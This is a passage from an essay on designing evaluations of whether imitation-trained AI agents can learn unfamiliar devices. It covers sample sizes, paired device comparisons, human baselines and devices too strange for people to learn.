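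Giving the controller 100 attempts on each device doesn't narrow this range. If researchers treated all 2,000 attempts as independent, they would get a misleadingly narrow interval of 68% to 72%. A controller that hasn't learned how a hovercraft handles will probably crash it all 100 times. The extra attempts help to show whether it can control that hovercraft, but they don't show how it would do with a different one. If it succeeded on 56 of 80 devices, the interval would be 59% to 79%, so halving the width of the original range takes about four times as many devices.

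The maze experiment had 105 attempts with switches but only one kind of unfamiliar mechanism. Treating the attempts as independent would put the models' success rate below 4%. But the models might be able to learn nine out of ten new mechanisms, and switches might be the tenth. Guruprasad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing more unfamiliar mechanisms would make their conclusion much stronger. The Third Thumb study has the same limitation, since it tested nearly 600 people but only one device.

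All the models should use the same devices so that their results can be compared device by device. Suppose the version with RL learns 14 of 20 devices and the pure imitator learns 8. If the version with RL learns the imitator's 8 and six more, all six differences favor the same model, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. If the version with RL learns nine devices that the imitator doesn't, and the imitator learns three that the version with RL doesn't, the totals could still be 14 and 8, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

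The designers also have to say what wider group of devices the 20 represent. Twenty vans that differ only in their brakes count as twenty devices if the question is about brakes, but as roughly one if it is about new kinds of vehicle.

### Devices that are too strange for people

The main difficulty is that a device strange enough to be new to the AI may be unreasonably hard for people too. Dubey and colleagues made another version of their game that hid all the visual clues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had designed it and had played an earlier version hundreds of times. If an AI trained by imitation failed at that game, we would learn little about imitation.

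There is a mathematical reason to expect strangeness to slow every learner down. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, consider a learner that identifies an unknown rule by testing it on chosen inputs. It starts with some probability p for the correct rule. If every test provides at least one bit of information, it settles on an answer after at most

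⌊log₂(1/2p)⌋ + 1

tests, where the brackets mean rounding down. For a rule to which the learner gives a probability of one in a thousand, that is 9 tests, and for one in a million it is 19. The learner can also settle on the wrong rule if a more plausible one fits every test. Real devices are noisier than this, but the same principle applies to a person trying a headset for the first time.

ARC-AGI-3 deals with the problem by leaving out games that too few people could finish. This makes the test fairer but favours devices that suit what people already know. Those devices are also the most likely to resemble something in human recordings, so the filter removes some of the strangeness the test is supposed to measure.

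A better approach is to keep devices of varying difficulty and test people on all of them too. If people learn a device within an hour and the imitator doesn't, the failure counts against the imitator. If neither learns it, the result shows very little. Researchers can't audit a person's past as they can a training set, but they can ask participants about relevant experience, such as flying a hovercraft.

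Human difficulty can't replace the audit, though, because people and machines have trouble with different things. Most cyclists can't ride a bicycle with reversed steering until they have practiced for days, while a controller could handle it by changing one sign. An imitator that mastered the reversed bicycle in a second would learn faster than any human rider, but that wouldn't show that it could learn to use a headset.

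Real products, unlike random ones, are also designed to be easy to use. The Third Thumb's designer wanted almost anyone to be able to use it, and companies that sell vans and headsets want the same for their products. A headset with scrambled gestures is a good test of whether an agent can learn, but it probably exaggerates the trouble the agent would have with next year's headset. To estimate that trouble, researchers could ask designers to invent usable devices after the AI's training has ended, and keep those results separate from the results on random devices.
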